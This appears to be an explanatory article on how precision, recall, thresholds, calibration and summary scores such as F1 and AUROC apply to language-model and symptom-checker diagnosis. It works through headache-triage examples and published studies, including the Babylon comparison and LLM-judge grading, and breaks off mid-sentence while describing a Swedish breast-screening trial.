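# Precision and recall in language-model symptom diagnosis: why a high-precision model may miss conditions

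## What do precision and recall measure in diagnosis?

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can suggest conditions that might explain a person's symptoms. Precision is the share of the model's diagnoses that are correct, and recall is the share of people with a condition for whom the model names it. A model that names a condition only when it is nearly certain will usually be right when it does, but it will miss some people who have the condition.

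The terms precision and recall come from information retrieval, the study of how to find documents in a large collection. In medicine, precision is called positive predictive value and recall is called sensitivity. Researchers who test language models on diagnosis use these and several other measures, often without making their results comparable. *Large Language Models for Disease Diagnosis*, a review by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), describes one system by its accuracy (64%), another by its F1 score (above 0.94 for some common diseases) and a third by the area under its ROC curve (0.96). Readers can't rank the three systems from these figures, and none of the figures alone gives the number of patients missed.

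### Four outcomes, and the ratios between them

Suppose 10,000 people report a headache to an online tool, and 100 of them have a serious cause, such as meningitis or bleeding around the brain. The prevalence, meaning the share of the tool's users who have a serious cause, is 1%. The tool flags 200 people as possibly having a serious cause, and 60 of them do.

| | Serious cause | No serious cause | Total |
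|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 true positives (TP) | 140 false positives (FP) | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 false negatives (FN) | 9,760 true negatives (TN) | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A false positive is a condition the model lists for someone who does not have it, and a false negative, or miss, is a condition it omits for someone who does. A confusion matrix is a table that counts these errors and the correct results, and the usual measures are all ratios calculated from its cells.

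| Machine-learning name | Medical name | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 60 / 200 = 30% |
| Recall | Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| True negative rate | Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 9,760 / 9,900 = 98.6% |
| Negative predictive value | Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) | 9,760 / 9,800 = 99.6% |
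| Accuracy | Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 9,820 / 10,000 = 98.2% |

Recall and specificity group people by whether their symptoms have a serious cause, which nobody knows while the person is using the tool. Precision and negative predictive value group people by whether the tool warned them. For this reason, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) calls them the more clinically relevant pair. Someone who has just seen a warning wants to know the precision, which is the three in ten chance that the warning is right. But precision doesn't count the 40 people with a serious cause who saw no warning, so anyone responsible for all 10,000 users also needs recall.

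Negative predictive value barely reflects those 40 misses when a condition is rare, because they are counted alongside 9,760 healthy people. A value of 99.6% is less reassuring than it sounds, since a person picked at random from the 10,000 already had a 99% chance of having no serious cause.

Accuracy is a worse measure, because a tool that flagged nobody would be right about 9,900 people out of 10,000 and score 99%, beating the 98.2% of the tool that found 60 serious cases. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to accuracy weighting false positives and false negatives equally. Accuracy is also the measure researchers have used most. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) cites a meta-analysis in which about 97% of the reported results were error rates, which are one minus accuracy.

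"False positive rate" usually means the share of people without the condition whom the tool flags, which is 140 of 9,900, or 1.4%. Some writers use the same phrase for the share of flags that are wrong, which is 140 of 200, or 70%.

### Why precision changes with prevalence

Now suppose a hospital clinic adopts the headache tool, and 1,000 of the 10,000 people who use it there have a serious cause. Keep recall at 60% and specificity at 98.6%. The tool finds 600 serious cases and wrongly flags about 127 of the other 9,000 people, so its precision is 82.5%, up from 30%. Nothing in the software has changed. The general relation is

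precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

and the same recall and specificity give very different results along its range:

| Serious cases per 10,000 users | Found | Missed | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 141 | 4% |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 140 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 127 | 82.5% |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 71 | 98% |

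The bottom row shows a balanced test set, half ill and half well, which is a common design. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for radiologists, report that studies submitted for regulatory approval usually have a prevalence of about 50%, mainly because a realistic prevalence would require very large samples. Their example is a tool that detects unsuspected blood clots in the lungs on scans and is cleared for sale in Europe and the United States. Its sensitivity is 94% and its specificity 95%, which gives a precision of about 95% in a balanced study. In a hospital where 3% of the scans show such a clot, precision is 37%, so nearly two in three flags are false alarms.

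Even a very accurate test can have low precision when what it detects is rare. Hand and colleagues give the example of a fraud detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, 91% of the transactions it flags are legitimate. Precision measured in a hospital or on a balanced test set therefore does not apply to the general public, among whom serious causes of common symptoms are rare.

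This arithmetic assumes that recall and specificity stay the same when the model moves from one setting to the other. They should if ill people present in the same way in both, which Flores and colleagues consider a reasonable assumption in many clinical settings. The assumption is less safe for a symptom checker, because people who reach a hospital often have more advanced disease and a fuller record than people typing at home. Recall may therefore fall along with precision.

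### Thresholds, discrimination and calibration

Many diagnostic systems compute a score or probability for each person and flag everyone above a chosen threshold. Each threshold produces its own two-by-two table, and therefore its own precision and recall. This pair of values is called the operating point. The headache tool's operating point is 30% precision and 60% recall. Raising the threshold generally increases precision and lowers recall. A chatbot that answers in prose may have no visible score, but it still has an operating point, which depends on its instructions and how it tends to answer.

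Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model used before surgery to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They used data on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, the model classed 578 women as high risk. Of these, 414 had cancer and 164 did not, so precision was 72%. The model classed the other 20 women with cancer as low risk, so recall was 95%. The threshold is deliberately low because unnecessary extensive surgery does less harm than inadequate surgery on a cancer.

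Two properties of the scores underlie any operating point. Discrimination is how well the scores separate people who have the condition from people who do not, regardless of the threshold. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the cases given a probability of 20% should have the condition. ADNEX discriminated well. For a randomly chosen pair of women, one with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour, it gave the woman with the malignant tumour the higher probability about 91% of the time. Its calibration was weaker, as the group had 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied.

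A system can have good discrimination without good calibration, or the reverse. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would keep the women in the same order, so discrimination would not change, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold and recall would fall to zero. Conversely, a headache tool that gave each of its 10,000 users a 1% chance of a serious cause would be perfectly calibrated if 100 of them had one, but it would not help find those 100. Weather forecasters call this kind of prediction a climatological forecast. A threshold of "20% likely" therefore means a 20% chance only if the system is calibrated, and calibration is not evidence that the system can identify the people who are ill.

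### Two curves, and a dispute about them

To see all of a system's operating points at once, researchers plot a curve with one point for each threshold.

A precision-recall curve plots recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis. Strict thresholds, which flag few people, are towards the left, and lenient ones are towards the right. A perfect system reaches the top right corner. The baseline is the prevalence of the condition, because that is the precision a tool would average if it flagged people at random. For the headache tool the baseline is 1%, so a precision of 30% is 30 times better than chance. In a balanced test set, where half the people have the condition, the baseline would be 50%.

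A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve also shows recall, but on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis shows the share of people without the condition whom the system flags, or 1 − specificity. Random flagging gives a diagonal line, and a good curve bows towards the top left corner. The area under the curve (AUROC) is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, which is the 91% in the ADNEX example.

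For rare conditions, the precision-recall curve is usually more informative than the ROC curve. On a ROC plot, the headache tool has a false positive rate of 1.4% and a recall of 60%. If its false positives doubled from 140 to 280, its point would move less than 1.5 millimetres on a plot ten centimetres wide. Precision would fall from 30% to about 18%, a change that would be obvious on a precision-recall plot and to staff at the follow-up clinic.

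Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made the best-known case for this advice in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. In one example, two datasets of 20 cases each both give a recall and a specificity of 60%, but precision is 60% in the dataset with ten positives and 33% in the one with five. They concluded that readers can easily misread specificity in ROC plots when negatives far outnumber positives. Many authors have since stretched the advice into a broader rule that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is a better score than AUROC for comparing models on rare conditions.

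Two papers from 2024 dispute that rule. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated the same classifier at different prevalences. Its ROC curve did not change. At the same point on that curve, precision was 0.87 with one positive for every nine negatives and 0.39 with one for every ninety-nine. They argue that the ROC curve hides nothing, because it describes the classifier itself, while the precision-recall curve describes the classifier in one particular dataset.

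McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 424 papers that repeat the rule, 167 of them with no citation for it, and they dispute the rule itself. When a model ranks a healthy person just above an ill one, correcting the order raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking. It raises AUPRC more near the top, among the people the model rates most likely to be ill. That emphasis is wrong if missed cases are the main worry, because the ill people missed even at a lenient threshold rank low. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUROC for tasks such as early cancer screening. They also prove that AUPRC can favour improvements for groups in which the condition is more common.

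Klontzas and colleagues still recommend AUPRC where prevalence is low, as does *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction*. That study tested models that predict from images of tumour tissue whether a tumour is positive for HER2, a protein that guides treatment. The models' AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74 looks passable, but their AUPRC was 0.41 to 0.45, against a floor of 0.21. The most alarming result was their sensitivity at the default threshold, which was about 0.07 to 0.08, so they missed more than nine positive cases in ten.

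The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest, because much of their dispute is about the areas under the curves rather than the curves themselves. An area averages over thresholds that nobody would use. The critics have the better argument when choosing between models before anyone knows where they will be used, and AUROC is the safer score for that purpose. Someone about to release a tool to a known population needs the precision and recall at the intended threshold and at that population's prevalence. A precision-recall curve shows these directly if it is drawn using the right prevalence.

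### F1 is a value judgement

Developers often want one number, and the usual choice is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The headache tool's F1 is 0.40. The second form of the formula gives false positives and false negatives the same weight, so tools that make different errors can have the same score. A more cautious tool that flags only 50 of the 10,000 people, and is right about 30 of them, has a precision of 60% and a recall of 30%. Its F1 is also 0.40, but it raises 20 false alarms instead of 140 and misses 70 serious cases instead of 40. Calling the two tools equal means deciding that sparing 120 people a false alarm makes up for leaving 30 more people with a dangerous headache unwarned. That is a value judgment, which might be defensible for some conditions and follow-up tests.

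The F-beta score makes the weighting explicit:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, the Fβ score is F1. With β = 2, one miss weighs as much as four false positives, and the first tool scores higher, 0.50 to 0.33. With β = 0.5, one false positive weighs as much as four misses, and the second tool scores higher. The value of β has to come from what Hand and colleagues call "external considerations", not from the data. In medicine, that means the harm that each kind of error does.

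F1 also depends on prevalence, because precision does. At the hospital clinic with 1,000 serious cases, the unchanged headache tool would have an F1 of 0.69. F1 leaves out true negatives as well. *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (Hand, Christen and Kirielle, 2020) traces the measure to document retrieval in the 1970s. The omission makes sense there, since it matters little how many irrelevant documents a search correctly leaves out, but diagnosis includes correctly identifying people who are healthy.

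Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 performance measures by two criteria. A good measure should, on average, give its best score to the correct probabilities, and it should either be purely statistical or properly account for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure to fail both, and the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps that finding. Klontzas and colleagues nonetheless strongly recommend F1 over accuracy when fewer than 40% of patients have the disease. F1 does avoid one failure of accuracy, since a tool that flags nobody when 1% of patients have the disease scores 99% on accuracy but zero on F1. The case for F1 over reporting precision and recall side by side is much weaker, because reporting both lets the people affected decide how to weigh misses against false alarms.

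## How are they counted when a model gives one answer or a list?

The headache tool either flags a user or does not, so every user falls into one of four cells. A chatbot chooses among thousands of conditions and may name one, several or none. Researchers must decide what counts as a correct answer before they can count its errors, and they use the same few terms for measures that rest on different decisions. In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (2025), a comparison of models on clinical tasks, "accuracy" means the share of the correct options that a model selected, which is recall. *Towards Explainable Conversational AI for Early Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that ranks several diseases, but its "precision" and "recall" cover only the first-ranked disease.

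### One forced answer

Suppose every patient has one condition and the model must name exactly one. Each wrong answer is then a false positive for the condition named and a false negative for the condition missed. Across the whole test, false positives and false negatives are equal in number, so precision, recall, F1 and accuracy are all equal. This kind of test can't measure how many conditions a model would miss by withholding doubtful answers, because the model must always give an answer.

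Precision and recall separate once the model may decline to answer. If each patient has one condition, then

recall = precision × share of patients who get an answer

A model that answers for 40% of patients with 95% precision would have a recall of 38%. *Generalistic or Specific Embeddings, Which is Better?* (2026) reports a smaller gap between precision and recall. It compares programs that match clinical text to diagnostic codes, most of which always returned one code. A keyword-matching method called BM25 returned nothing for 393 of 3,664 queries, so its recall was 22.7%, lower than its precision of 25.4%.

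### One list, eight scores

Doctors and chatbots usually give a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Suppose one of the headache tool's users has bleeding around the brain, and a chatbot lists migraine, tension headache, bleeding around the brain, sinusitis and meningitis. Suppose also that a panel of doctors wrote a reference list for the same symptoms, containing bleeding around the brain, meningitis, migraine and a torn neck artery.

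| Score | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | Is the true condition first? | 0 |
| Top-5 accuracy | Is it among the first five? | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | What is one divided by its position? | 0.33 |
| Recall, true condition | What share of the true conditions is on the list? | 1 of 1 = 1 |
| Precision, true condition | What share of the list is true? | 1 of 5 = 0.2 |
| Recall, reference list | What share of the doctors' conditions is on the list? | 3 of 4 = 0.75 |
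| Precision, reference list | What share of the list is also on the doctors' list? | 3 of 5 = 0.6 |
| All-or-nothing | Are all four of the doctors' conditions on the list? | 0 |

When there is one true condition, top-5 accuracy is the same as recall, and the other four entries don't affect it. Only one of the five entries can be correct, so the highest possible precision is 0.2, even though that looks low.

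Both precision figures in the table are shares of the names on one list, whereas the headache tool's 30% was a share of people. *Evaluating Rare Disease Diagnostic Performance in Symptom Checkers* (2025) also counts people, defining precision as the share of simulated patients with a given disease on their list who actually had it. A user who sees meningitis in fifth place needs that figure, which changes with prevalence.

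A patient may also have more than one condition. If the user with the bleed also has anaemia and the list omits it, recall is 0.5. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) would count the case as a full success, because it requires only one of the true diagnoses. *MedReaMM* (2026), which tests models that read images as well as text, reports two figures for such cases. Assuming the bleed is the main diagnosis, the list would pass on "primary" recall but fail on "complete" recall, which requires every diagnosis.

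What recall measures depends on who wrote the reference list. The lists in *Social Chain of Thought* (2026) came from physicians, who curated the benchmark's 570 cases. *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) has about 1.3 million synthetic patients, and a commercial rule-based program wrote their differentials. High recall on those differentials therefore means agreement with the program. The dataset also excludes any patient whose true condition the program left off its list.

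*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) argues that graders should judge a list on the evidence available when the model wrote it, not in hindsight. Putting migraine first may be reasonable even if a later scan finds a bleed. The rubric gives its lowest mark only to lists that omit a dangerous condition despite evidence for it. It also cites an evaluation of 21 models, which were weaker at differential diagnoses than at final ones.

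### What a longer list buys

In *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* (2024), Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues gave 75 difficult hospital cases to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are long out of date. GPT-4's lists averaged about nine diagnoses. The recall figures below come from the paper, and the precision figures are calculated from the length of the list.

| Diagnoses counted | Recall | Precision |
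|---|---|---|
| First only | 22% | 22% |
| First three | 42% | 14% |
| Whole list | 68% | about 7% |

The second and third diagnoses together added 20 percentage points of recall. The next six or so added 26, which is less per diagnosis, as expected if the model lists its better guesses first. But a longer list improves recall only when the model stays the same. Over four runs per case, GPT-3.5 produced an average of 30 different diagnoses, about twice as many as GPT-4, but its lists included the right one in only 48% of cases.

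The choice of list length can also change whether a model meets a standard. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) set a minimum standard for diagnosing very rare diseases. None of eight small models could meet it when only the first answer counted, but four could when any of five answers counted. One of the four that still failed usually named just one disease, so its top-5 score was effectively a top-1 score. Even with five guesses, the small models found only 2% to 8% of the rarest diseases, compared with roughly 40% of less rare ones.

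### The Babylon study

In June 2018 the British company Babylon Health compared its symptom checker with seven general practitioners (GPs). The checker was a network of disease and symptom probabilities, not a language model, but the study is a useful early example because it measured precision and recall for doctors and software on the same kind of list. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018) first reported the results, and *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (Baker, Perov and colleagues, 2020) is the peer-reviewed version. Other GPs played the patients, working from 100 written cases (vignettes) that each had one true condition.

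| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Seven doctors, average | 83.9% | 43.6% |
| Babylon's system | 80.0% | 44.4% |

Doctors also differ in how they balance recall and precision. Doctor E included the true condition in 90.0% of cases with a precision of 33.9%, while Doctor G included it in 84.3% with a precision of 56.5%. Babylon's system displayed a condition if it passed thresholds that combined the condition's probability and severity. The researchers could make the system resemble one doctor or another by moving these thresholds.

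Razzaki and colleagues also asked three judges to rate the lists. An independent senior doctor rated 83% of the system's lists "okay" or better, while two of Babylon's own GPs gave that rating to 52% and 53%. When the researchers retuned the system for higher precision and lower recall, both GPs' ratings rose markedly. The researchers called this anecdotal because they had too little data to test it. If it holds more widely, developers who tune a system to please clinical reviewers may lose recall without noticing.

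On a separate set of 30 vignettes, doctors put the true condition first more often than the system did (75.3% vs. 70.0% of cases), but the system included it in its top three more often (96.7% vs. 90.3%). Each difference amounts to fewer than two vignettes.

Coiera (2018), in *Paper Review*, objected that Babylon had tested the system only on conditions it covered and had run no statistical tests. Coiera also pointed to Doctor B, who saw more cases than any other doctor and had a recall of only 64.1%. The other six doctors average 87.3% recall and 44.7% precision, both higher than the system's. Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018), in *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, a letter to *The Lancet*, concluded that the system might perform significantly worse than doctors. Babylon replied that Doctor B was a registered, practising doctor and that the system still matched Doctors A and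 D (printed in full in Digital Health's *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’*, 2018). That is a fair defence of including Doctor B, but the comparison is too weak to establish that the system and the doctors were equal, because leaving out one of the seven doctors can reverse it.

Babylon went public in 2021 and collapsed two years later. According to Healthcare Dive, two of its American subsidiaries filed for liquidation in August 2023 after a deal to take the company private failed. Sifted's *Babylon finds buyer for its UK business* (2023) reports that the company sold its British clinical services and that the division that held the symptom checker filed to appoint administrators.

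### A hit rate of 97.4%

*Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* (Sarvari and Al-fagih, 2025, *JMIRx Med*) reports much higher figures. Sarvari and Al-fagih gave language models the records of 1,000 hospital admissions, with an average of 14.4 diagnostic codes per patient. Another language model, the judge, compared each reply with the codes and marked every recorded diagnosis as a hit, a miss or not inferable from the data. Google's Gemini 2.5 had the best hit rate under the stricter of two judges, at 97.4% (5,767 of 5,921 diagnoses).

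A hit rate measures only recall, so a model that listed every known condition would score perfectly. Sarvari and Al-fagih chose not to measure precision because hospital bills omit some real conditions, so a diagnosis missing from the bill isn't necessarily wrong. The reason is sound, but false positives go uncounted. The instructions for the 97.4% run also invited up to three alternatives for every main diagnosis.

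The denominator matters as much. The judge excluded 8,482 of the sample's 14,403 codes, or 59%. Some, such as homelessness, are not diagnoses. Others are real conditions that the record lacked evidence for, such as an irregular heartbeat in a record with no heart tracing. Excluding these codes is reasonable for comparing how well models read a record, but the resulting score is not the share of a patient's conditions that a model would find. A person typing symptoms at home also supplies far less evidence than a hospital record does.

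The order of the judge's questions also favoured the models. The judge first checked whether the model had named a diagnosis, and checked whether the data supported it only if the model had not. An unsupported diagnosis could therefore count as a hit if the model named it, but not as a miss if the model left it out. OpenAI's o4-mini had 4,630 hits, a fifth fewer than Gemini, yet its hit rate was 91.8% because the judge excused more of its omissions. Gemini's hits were 40% of all 14,403 codes, and o4-mini's were 32%. These percentages understate recall because they count homelessness as a missed diagnosis, but they give a lower bound, which the published rates do not.

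### Who decides what matches

Every score described so far depends on deciding whether two names mean the same disease. *H-DDx* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that 22 models used 4,905 different phrases for their diagnoses in 730 cases. Software can compare phrases by similarity, as *MedReaMM* does in part, and doctors can read them, but slowly. Language models can judge matches faster than doctors, but they accounted for only about 5% of the evaluations in Zhou and colleagues' 2024 review.

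Changing the judge can change the result more than changing the model. In Sarvari and Al-fagih's study, one version of GPT-4o with one set of instructions scored between 99.3% and 99.5% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and 93.0% when GPT-4.1 was, so the apparent miss rate was at least ten times higher with GPT-4.1. GPT-4 Turbo had credited a reply with naming a dangerous heart rhythm because it mentioned heart failure, and had counted unemployment as a correct diagnosis. No clinician checked either judge's grades.

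Two physicians reviewed 70 decisions by a judge for *ROUNDS* (2026), a test of how models revise diagnoses. They confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted, although it rarely rejected a valid one. The judge thus had high recall but mediocre precision, which inflates the scores of the models it grades. If the same rate held throughout a test, a reported accuracy of 60% would drop to about 41% after correction.

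Human graders also disagree with each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a model judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), the original expert panels' scores for differentials had a correlation of 0.52 with those of a jury of models, but only 0.11 with those of a second human panel. The second panel rescored only 30 cases, but the low correlation suggests that doctors barely agree on what makes a good list.

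Researchers also disagree about how to score near misses. Lim and colleagues give a wrong answer partial credit based on how close it is to the correct disease in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. MediPhi, a small medical model, ranked 20th on top-5 accuracy but 2nd under this scheme, because its wrong answers tended to be in the right area of medicine. Sarvari and Al-fagih object to grading by category because type 1 and type 2 diabetes can fall in the same category, even though confusing them is a serious error. Lim and colleagues' formula would give that error half credit. It would give a quarter credit for diagnosing bacterial meningitis as migraine, because ICD-10 classifies both as diseases of the nervous system.

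*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), a benchmark of emergency patients with chest pain, grades near misses by their consequences instead. A wrong main diagnosis gets two points out of five if the emergency treatment would be similar, and one if it would differ. A list that omits a time-critical condition also gets one point, however close its other entries are. This scheme is better for counting dangerous misses, because a wrong diagnosis from the right chapter doesn't help a patient with meningitis.

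## Why does waiting for certainty cause missed conditions?

A diagnostic system can miss an illness even when it judges the evidence correctly, because ill and healthy people often report the same symptoms. *Pitfalls in the Diagnosis of Posterior Circulation Stroke in the Emergency Setting* reports that strokes at the back of the brain often cause dizziness, headache, nausea and vomiting, which ambulance crews don't usually recognize as signs of a stroke. Conversely, between 20% and more than 40% of the patients doctors assess for a suspected stroke have something else, according to *Frequency and Characteristics of Non-Neurological and Neurological Stroke Mimics*. In *Presenting symptoms and diagnostic accuracy of prehospital stroke scales*, a Norwegian study of suspected mild strokes, dizziness was more common among patients who had not had a stroke. Yet 26.3% of those who had were dizzy,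 the same share as had a weak arm.

Someone who reports only dizziness and nausea has a small but real chance of a stroke. A system that names a stroke only when nearly certain will leave it out, which will be correct for most such people.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a calibrated model sorts the headache tool's 10,000 users by their probability of a serious cause.

| Probability | People | Serious causes among them |
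|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 |
| 20% | 150 | 30 |
| 5% | 600 | 30 |
| About 0.1% | 9,200 | 10 |

The developer can then choose how far down this table to go.

| Groups flagged | People flagged | Found | Missed | False positives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% only | 50 | 30 | 70 | 20 | 60% | 30% |
| 20% and above | 200 | 60 | 40 | 140 | 30% | 60% |
| 5% and above | 800 | 90 | 10 | 710 | 11% | 90% |
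| Everyone | 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 1% | 100% |

The second row is the headache tool's usual operating point. The first row matches the more cautious tool that had the same F1 score, so the two tools could be the same model with different thresholds. If the developer required 90% certainty, the model would flag nobody and miss all 100 serious cases, even though its probabilities are correct. Of the 150 people given a 20% probability, 30 are ill, but nothing they typed distinguishes them from the other 120.

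For a calibrated model, the expected precision is the average probability among the people it flags. The expected recall is the sum of those people's probabilities divided by the sum of everyone's. Raising the threshold removes the people with the lowest probabilities from the flagged group, which raises the expected precision but reduces the expected recall.

Each added group also brings more false positives per case found. Adding the 20% group finds 30 more cases, with four false positives for each. Adding the 5% group finds another 30, with 19 false positives for each, and finding the last ten cases adds 919 for each. The tool is then flagging everyone, so its precision equals the prevalence. Every precision-recall curve of this kind ends at that precision, according to *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025).

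Raising the threshold can only lower recall or leave it unchanged, because it never adds anyone to the flagged group. Precision usually rises, but *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (Hughes-Oliver, 2018) shows that it can also fall. This can't happen if a higher score always means a higher chance of disease, as it does for a calibrated model, but one of Hughes-Oliver's examples breaks this condition. Scaled to ten ill and ten healthy people, a threshold of 0.30 flags eight of the ill and four of the healthy. Raising it to 0.35 drops two ill people and no healthy ones, so recall falls from 80% to 60% and precision from 67% to 60%. A developer who raises the threshold of a model with badly ordered scores may therefore miss more cases without improving precision.

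### Naming only the likeliest disease

A model that names only the likeliest disease can miss a dangerous condition even if it has no confidence threshold. Suppose 1,000 people have the same symptoms, and 550 of them have disease A, 300 have disease B and 150 have disease C, which is dangerous. A is the best single guess for each person, so the model always answers A. It is right 550 times, but its recall is 100% for A and zero for B and C. Varying its answers would make it less accurate. If it named the three diseases at random in their true proportions, it would be right only about 415 times.

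The model would still miss the people with C if its threshold were lowered to 10%. C has a probability of 15%, which would pass, but the model gives only one answer and A is more likely. More accurate probabilities would not help, because the model's probabilities are already exactly right.

Always answering A is the best policy only if every error does equal harm. Flores and colleagues criticise accuracy for making this assumption. If missing C did more than about 3.7 times as much harm as missing A, C would be the better single answer. Listing both A and C would find all 150 people with C, with a precision of 15% for that disease.

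The problem gets worse when the risk is split among several serious diseases. Suppose each of the 50 headache users with a 60% chance of a serious cause has a 25% chance of bleeding around the brain, a 20% chance of meningitis, a 15% chance of a torn neck artery and a 40% chance of migraine. Migraine is the most likely single disease, even though each person is more likely than not to have a serious one. A model limited to one answer would therefore name migraine for all 50 people and miss all 30 serious cases.

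### Early, atypical and rare cases

A confidence threshold systematically excludes sick people whose symptoms give the least evidence of their disease, or whose disease is so rare that ordinary evidence is not enough.

Early in an illness, the most distinctive signs may not have appeared. Meningitis can look like flu on its first day, so a calibrated model should give meningitis a low probability. That probability may pass the threshold a day later, when treatment is less likely to work.

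Rare diseases start from a lower probability. Bayes' rule gives the effect of symptoms on that probability:

odds after symptoms = odds before symptoms × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the symptoms are in people with a disease than in people without it. Suppose the ratio is 50 for each of two diseases. If one user in 100 has the first disease, the symptoms raise its probability from 1% to 34%. If one user in 10,000 has the second, the symptoms raise its probability from 0.01% to only 0.5%. A model that lists only diseases with a probability of at least 20% would include the first and omit the second, although the evidence for both is equally strong.

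This fits the results of *One Score, Two Decisions*, in which small models found far fewer of the rarest diseases than of less rare ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 176 cases from the television drama *House M.D.* The models named the right disease in 16% to 39% of cases. This is weaker evidence about rarity, because the test had no common diseases for comparison and scriptwriters choose puzzling cases.

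The best evidence is on atypical cases, although it concerns doctors rather than language models. *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine* (Harada, Kawamura and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 papers, and all but one reported some link between unusual symptoms and missed, wrong or late diagnoses. One of the papers covered 434,877 people with heart attacks. Those without chest pain were less likely to have the right diagnosis when they were admitted to hospital. They were also older on average than those with chest pain (74 vs. 67) and more often women (49% vs. 38%).

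Hindsight may explain some of this link, since a reviewer who knows that doctors missed a stroke may be more likely to call its symptoms unusual. A small experiment in the same review is less prone to this bias because the researchers chose the cases in advance. In it, 35% of physicians misdiagnosed a stroke with mild symptoms, while none misdiagnosed a typical one.

Average recall hides these differences. Suppose 60 of the 100 seriously ill headache users have textbook symptoms and 40 do not. A tool that finds 54 of the textbook cases and 6 of the others has 60% recall overall, but 90% for textbook cases and 15% for the rest. Adding more textbook cases to the test would raise the average, but the tool would still miss 85% of the other cases.

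*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a small pilot. Nazzal gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small and now outdated OpenAI model, 45 invented cases in three wordings each. The model had to decide whether Alzheimer-type decline or depression explained the patient's memory problems. It was right in 93.5% of the 108 trials that had a correct answer. All seven errors were Alzheimer-type cases that it attributed to depression, so its precision for Alzheimer-type decline was 100% and its recall was 87%. Five of the errors came from the nine trials with moderate evidence of Alzheimer-type decline and some conflicting signs of depression, although the model's average stated confidence in those nine trials was 73%. Nine trials based on three cases are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that high overall accuracy can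 hide poor performance on one type of case.

### When precision and recall rise together

The trade-off applies to a fixed model with fixed information. Better information can improve both measures.

Suppose the headache tool asks the 150 people in the 20% group whether their headache reached full strength within a minute. Of the 30 ill people, 26 answer yes, as do 14 of the 120 others. Their answers divide the group into 40 people with a 65% chance of a serious cause and 110 with a chance of about 4%. A tool with a threshold of 50% would now flag 90 people instead of 50, and 56 of the 90 would be ill. Its recall would rise from 30% to 56%, and its precision from 60% to 62%.

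The benefit of asking the question would be less clear for a tool with a 10% threshold. The tool would no longer flag the four ill people who answered no, so recall would fall from 60% to 56%, but false positives would fall from 140 to 34. Like the question, a blood test or scan moves people away from the middle-range probabilities where a threshold causes the most errors.

Better discrimination has the same effect without new information from the patient, because the model makes better use of the information it already has. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is an example, although its software reads X-ray images and is not a language model. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and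 highlighted suspicious areas.

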